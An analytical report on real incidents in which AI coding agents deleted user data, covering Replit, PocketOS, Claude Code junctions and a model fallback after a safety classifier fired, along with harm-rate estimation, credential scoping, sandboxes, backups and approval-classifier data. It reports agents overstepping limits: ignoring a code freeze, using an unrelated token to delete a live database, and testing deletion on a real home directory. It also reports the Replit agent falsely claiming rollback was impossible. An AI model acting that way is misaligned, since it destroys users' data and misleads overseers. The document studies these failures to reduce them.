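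1. Guillemot's coding agents kept filling the machine's temporary directory with junk. The developer asked Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, to give each agent a temporary space that would be cleared automatically.
2. Fable wrote a script to detect which agents were still running, so that it wouldn't delete their files. Guillemot replied that the script seemed too complicated.
3. Fable then started a critical review of its own design, which Guillemot had not requested.
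4. The review set off a safety classifier twice. The tool switched first to Claude Opus 5 and then to the older Claude Opus 4.8.
5. Opus 4.8 noticed that a link inside the temporary directory could lead a deletion to files stored elsewhere. It wrote a "safe" script that was supposed to delete only things inside the temporary directory.
6. To prove that the script worked, Opus 4.8 tried it on Guillemot's home directory. The protection failed and the files were gone.

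The temporary directory and its junk files remained. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* puts the loss at 700 gigabytes, including a week's work. Guillemot recovered much of it, because many files were also on GitHub and OpenAI's Codex could reconstruct others from fragments on the disk. But the development environment, which had taken years to build, was lost.

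Accounts of the final mistake differ. According to 凤凰网's *Claude安全机制大翻车，AI怒删开发者700GB主目录* (2026), the script correctly identified the home directory as off limits during the test, but a later cleanup step reused a variable that still held the directory's path and deleted the directory. In both versions, Opus 4.8 tested a deletion tool with the path of a real directory when an empty folder would have worked as well.

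The accident doesn't prove that the switch to an older model caused the loss. Fable started the review, and nobody reran the job with it to see whether it would have made the same mistake. A newer model can fail in a similar way, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*. There is also no count of how often the tool falls back and nothing goes wrong, so we can't calculate a harm rate for fallbacks from this case.

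Whether a less capable model is a good fallback depends on what the fallback is meant to prevent. 凤凰网 describes the classifier as covering file deletion as well as fields such as cybersecurity and biotechnology. A less capable model is a sensible choice if the worry is that a user will misuse the model's knowledge. Lower capability may be a disadvantage in preventing accidents, because writing a safe deletion script takes skill. Anthropic's own tests don't suggest that older models are more careful. According to *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Anthropic found its Mythos model less destructive than the earlier Opus 4.6.

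The handover may add risk. Whatever Anthropic knew about Opus 4.8's harm rate probably came mostly from jobs that Opus 4.8 had started itself. Here it took over a half-finished design from another model, in the middle of a review, on a task that the classifier had already flagged as risky. Even if a model's good record across all its work is accurate, it could be a poor guide to what the model does in that position.

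## What do accidents with deployed agents show?

Simulated tasks contain only the hazards that their designers thought to include, so accidents on real systems can reveal others, such as a test copy full of links to the original files. Three accidents from 2025 and 2026 have been described in detail, though most of the details come from the people whose data the agents deleted.

### Replit's agent and the code freeze

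Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for software companies. In July 2025, he had been building an app for nine days by describing it to the AI agent of Replit, an online programming platform. According to SaaStr, the agent had direct access to the live database because Replit then gave each app a single database for both testing and real use. Lemkin hadn't realized this.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, during which nothing was supposed to change, and had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. The platform had no way to enforce a freeze, so it existed only as text in the conversation. When some database queries returned no results, the agent ran destructive commands without permission and deleted the records of 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies.

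The agent then told Lemkin, incorrectly, that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, and The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covers database changes. SaaStr adds that the agent couldn't read Replit's internal documentation on backups.

Most of this account comes from Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data. The reason is less certain. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the agent as writing that it "panicked instead of thinking", but it wrote this afterwards, when Lemkin pressed it for an explanation. A language model can produce a plausible excuse even if something else caused it to run the commands.

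A script could have done this only if it had a command to reset the database. One that rebuilt test data could have, because the test database was the live one, and it would have kept running through the freeze unless someone switched it off. A skilled developer who didn't know the database was shared might have reset it on an ordinary day, but probably not after eleven warnings. Nobody has tested earlier models in the same position, but the agents that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2024 were safe in fewer than a third of the cases that required action, so there is little reason to expect an earlier model would have done better.

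### PocketOS and the borrowed token

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage their bookings. On April 24, 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, had an agent working in staging, a rehearsal environment that is supposed to be separate from the live service. The agent ran in Cursor, a code editor, and used Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes these steps:

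1. During a routine task, the agent ran into credentials that didn't match.
2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a unit of storage, at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS.
3. To do so it looked for an API token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains.
4. The token also worked for every other operation, including deleting live data.
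5. The agent sent one request that identified the volume only by an ID. Railway's system deleted the volume without asking for confirmation.
6. The volume contained the live database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds.

The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. The next day, people arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings, so Crane helped rebuild them from payment histories, calendars and emails. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, PocketOS worked from the old backup for two days until Railway recovered the rest of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

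Railway's account agrees on the main facts, including the request and the token (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). Abdelwahab explains that Railway recovered the data because it also keeps offsite backups for disasters, and adds that anyone who deleted the same volume from Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it. The older route the agent used had no such delay.

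The agent's reason again comes from a statement it wrote afterward, in which it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging.

An ordinary deployment script would have stopped with an error when the credentials didn't match, because it would have had no instruction to look for others. Abdelwahab argues that people know why they are running a command and that production differs from staging. That is usually true, but the GitLab engineer also knew which server was which and still emptied the wrong one. Still, a person would have been more likely to use the dashboard, where the mistake was reversible. There is no evidence on whether an earlier model would have done what this agent did.

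### Claude Code and the 614 junctions

In September 2026, a developer was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to repair software that analyzes historical stock-option data. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the instructions were to copy the necessary files, fix and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The first ten of eleven jobs went well. The last was to rebuild the "mirror", the copy used for testing.

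According to Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, the existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy. The copy contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but lead to another place on the disk. These junctions led to the live project, and the new script followed them and deleted the files there.

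The script deleted 55,550 files, by its log's count, in 103 seconds. Only 7,332 of them belonged to the mirror, and the other 48,218 were part of the live project. It also destroyed the file contents stored in Git, the program that kept the project's history, though the list of file names survived. The developer had no current copy anywhere else. The agent reported that it had broken something only after the script had finished.

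The loss was possible because the agent had access to the live files. The developer had told it not to change them, but nothing on the machine prevented it from doing so. Reddit users suggested recovery software and Windows shadow copies, but there is no report that either worked, and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the project's history as unrecoverable. All the coverage relies on the developer's own analysis in a Reddit post. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the post is no longer online, and Antipov adds that nobody has independently confirmed the loss.

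A skilled person could have caused this accident more easily than the other two. A programmer writing a quick script to remove an old copy might forget about the junctions too. The existing script did no harm only because it couldn't do the job. An earlier model might at least have warned about the danger, since the one that deleted Guillemot's home directory through a different mistake had first warned about links.

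### Routine acts in the wrong place

Every day, developers delete data they think nobody needs, and all three agents did the same. Other reports fit the same pattern. Gizmochina (2026) describes a script, written by OpenAI's Codex, that was supposed to remove Python's temporary folders but emptied a whole drive because of a misplaced backslash. In a forum post titled *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user reports losing about 240 gigabytes after asking Codex to move source code to another drive. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it.

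This suggests that keeping an agent's actions close to a trusted policy would not have helped, because the harmful action was a normal one. But whether an action is normal depends on the situation, including what the agent already had in front of it:

| Case | The routine part | What the agent had already seen |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Resetting a database that looks empty | Eleven warnings not to change anything |
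| PocketOS | Deleting a staging volume | A token from an unrelated file, and no request to delete anything |
| 48,000 files | Deleting an old copy | Folders that looked ordinary unless it checked their type |

Only the junction case fully supports the idea. Careful people who had read the same text would rarely do what the other two agents did, so a good imitation of such people would also give those actions a low probability. But the imitation would have to take the whole conversation into account, and recordings of ordinary work may include very few code freezes.

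A low probability under the reference may not be enough either, because a KL penalty does little to stop a rare action from becoming more common. If careful engineers would delete a volume in one of every 1,000 credential mismatches, an agent that did so in one of every 100 would add only about 0.014 nats to the KL divergence.

In the case of the junctions, the clearest sign of trouble was that a live project ended up with its files gone. Training could take this result into account through a penalty on the situations an agent reaches.

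### Why the reports give no harm rate

Nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without an accident. If agents carry out n tasks, each with harm rate h, and a share ρ of the accidents becomes public, the expected number of public accidents is

$$k=n\,h\,\rho$$

Three public accidents could come from 10 million tasks with a harm rate of 3 in 10 million, if every accident became public. They could just as well come from one million tasks with a harm rate of 3 in 10,000, if one accident in 100 became public. In these invented examples, the harm rates differ by a factor of 1,000, and only the lower one meets the earlier limit of one in a million.

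Reporting is also selective. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days, and the Reddit post about the junctions drew over 1,400 replies. Both posts included a memorable apology from the agent. Someone who restores a deleted folder in five minutes has much less reason to post about it, and a large company may prefer to say nothing. The number of jobs is known in the junction case, but one accident in eleven would be a badly biased estimate of the accident rate, because eleven successes would hardly have made news.

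Incident databases have the same problem because they are built from the same reports. The entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, lists significant data loss but doesn't mention the recovery. The AI Incident Database's entry, *Jer Crane*, does mention it. Neither entry includes a count of the tasks that went well.

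Even the number of harms depends on how harm is defined. If it means permanent data loss, only the junction case counts, because Lemkin and Crane got their data back. If it also includes a day of disrupted business, the PocketOS case counts too.

The companies that run these services can best measure the rate. Since the PocketOS accident, Railway has held every deleted volume for 48 hours, so it could count how many deletions agents request and how many of those the customers undo. The share undone would reasonably estimate how often an agent's deletion was a mistake, though it would miss mistakes nobody noticed in time. The same count for deletions from the dashboard would give a human rate for comparison. Railway would first have to distinguish agents from ordinary scripts, which its API did not do in April.

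Makers of coding agents could also review a random sample of sessions for damage, whether or not anyone complained, and publish the totals for each type of task. Cosmic cites related research by Anthropic in which only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared to be irreversible. That figure indicates how often agents could do permanent damage, not how often they do.

### Credentials and isolation

Designers can lower the harm rate of any reference policy by changing what surrounds it. Let a be the probability that a policy attempts something harmful during a task, s the probability that its surroundings block the attempt, and r the probability that people can undo the damage otherwise. Then

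$$h=a\,(1-s)(1-r)$$

In the earlier invented example, the human imitation succeeds in 60% of tasks and does harm in 6 of every 10,000. If backups could undo 95% of that harm, h would fall to 3 in 100,000. The ratio h/p would then be 5 in 100,000, the same as for the cautious script without backups. Backups would improve the script's ratio by the same factor. If a measure also makes tasks fail more often, the lower p offsets part of the gain.

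Narrow credentials raise s. Crane writes that every Railway token had full power over the account. According to Abdelwahab, Railway already had tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but the easiest way to create a token produced the broadest kind. Those limits restrict where a token works more than what it can do there, so a token for the live site's domains might still have been able to delete the live database. Crane also wants tokens limited by type of operation.

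The limits also have to cover every credential an agent can find. Railway now offers agents a connection with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and Abdelwahab writes that an agent can't "go rogue" through it. But an agent that can also run shell commands may still find an old token in a file. A script uses only the credentials its author gave it, while the PocketOS agent searched for more, so s depends partly on the policy.

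Replit separated its development and production databases after the accident, and its agent can now reach only the development database by default. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* explains that developers can try out changes to a database's structure there without risking live data. The separation adds a step, since someone has to apply the finished change to the live system.

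The mirror in the junction case was also meant to be an isolated workspace, but it was isolated only if the agent noticed which folders were links. A sandbox, which blocks a program's access to anything outside a permitted area, would have stopped the script at the first junction if the live project was outside that area. Claude Code has a sandbox, but Antipov notes that it doesn't work on Windows without WSL2, a component for running Linux. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone must configure each new capability.

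### Backups and delayed deletion

A backup raises r only if whatever destroys the data can't also destroy the backup. In 2024, Google Cloud deleted the systems of an Australian fund that managed $124 billion. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) reports that replication across regions did not stop the deletion, and that the fund kept its data because it had a backup with another company. In May 2026, less than a month after the PocketOS accident, Google Cloud blocked Railway's account and took Railway offline. A copy somewhere else would have protected a customer against that as well.

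Backups don't slow an agent down, and they mainly require storage and checks that they can be restored. They don't prevent outages, however. PocketOS recovered its data, but its customers still spent a Saturday doing emergency work by hand.

Delayed deletion avoids much of this because the data can be restored within minutes. It also protects against unforeseen mistakes, and for most tasks it doesn't change the success rate. The disk-space task is an exception, since files awaiting deletion still take up space.

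### What confirmation catches and what it costs

Crane wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a person typing the volume's name. Claude Code already asked users to approve commands by default, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of requests. Resilient Cyber cited an earlier figure of 93%.

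A high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading, because most requests are probably for safe commands. A direct test is more informative. Hyrax reports a comparison between human testers and Anthropic's classifier, an AI system that screens commands, on the same 1,053 dangerous commands:

| Reviewer | Dangerous commands blocked |
|---|---|
| Testers overall | 13.6% |
| Testers early in a session | about 17% |
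| Testers after 50 or more requests | about 5% |
| Classifier | 89% |

If real accidents resembled the test commands, a tired reviewer would reduce the harm rate by only 5%, while the classifier would reduce it by about 89%. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result because it has made the classifier's approval the default for most plans.

Asking people also takes time. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. Business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, although their teams may already have differed from the others. Cursor has a similar classifier, which blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. About 7% of chats using it are interrupted at least once, compared with roughly 40% previously at some business customers.

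Cursor keeps interruptions low by telling the agent why an action was blocked, so that the agent can often choose a safer one. This is efficient, but it relies on the agent to respond sensibly to obstacles, and the PocketOS agent responded to one by finding someone else's token.

Another way to reduce fatigue is to ask fewer questions. According to Hyrax, users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans but only 3% of single requests. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully, though some may simply have wanted a different design. If an agent asked only before irreversible actions, and these made up 0.8% of its actions, a reviewer would see one question per 125 actions and reach the fiftieth question after about 6,250.

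The software would have to recognize which actions are irreversible, and the reviewer would have to understand what they affect. A program could easily have flagged the PocketOS request because it contained an explicit command to delete a volume, but a reviewer who saw only the volume's ID might not have known it was live. In the junction case, the reviewer would have seen a script for deleting the old mirror. The developer had asked for a new mirror and would probably have approved the script.
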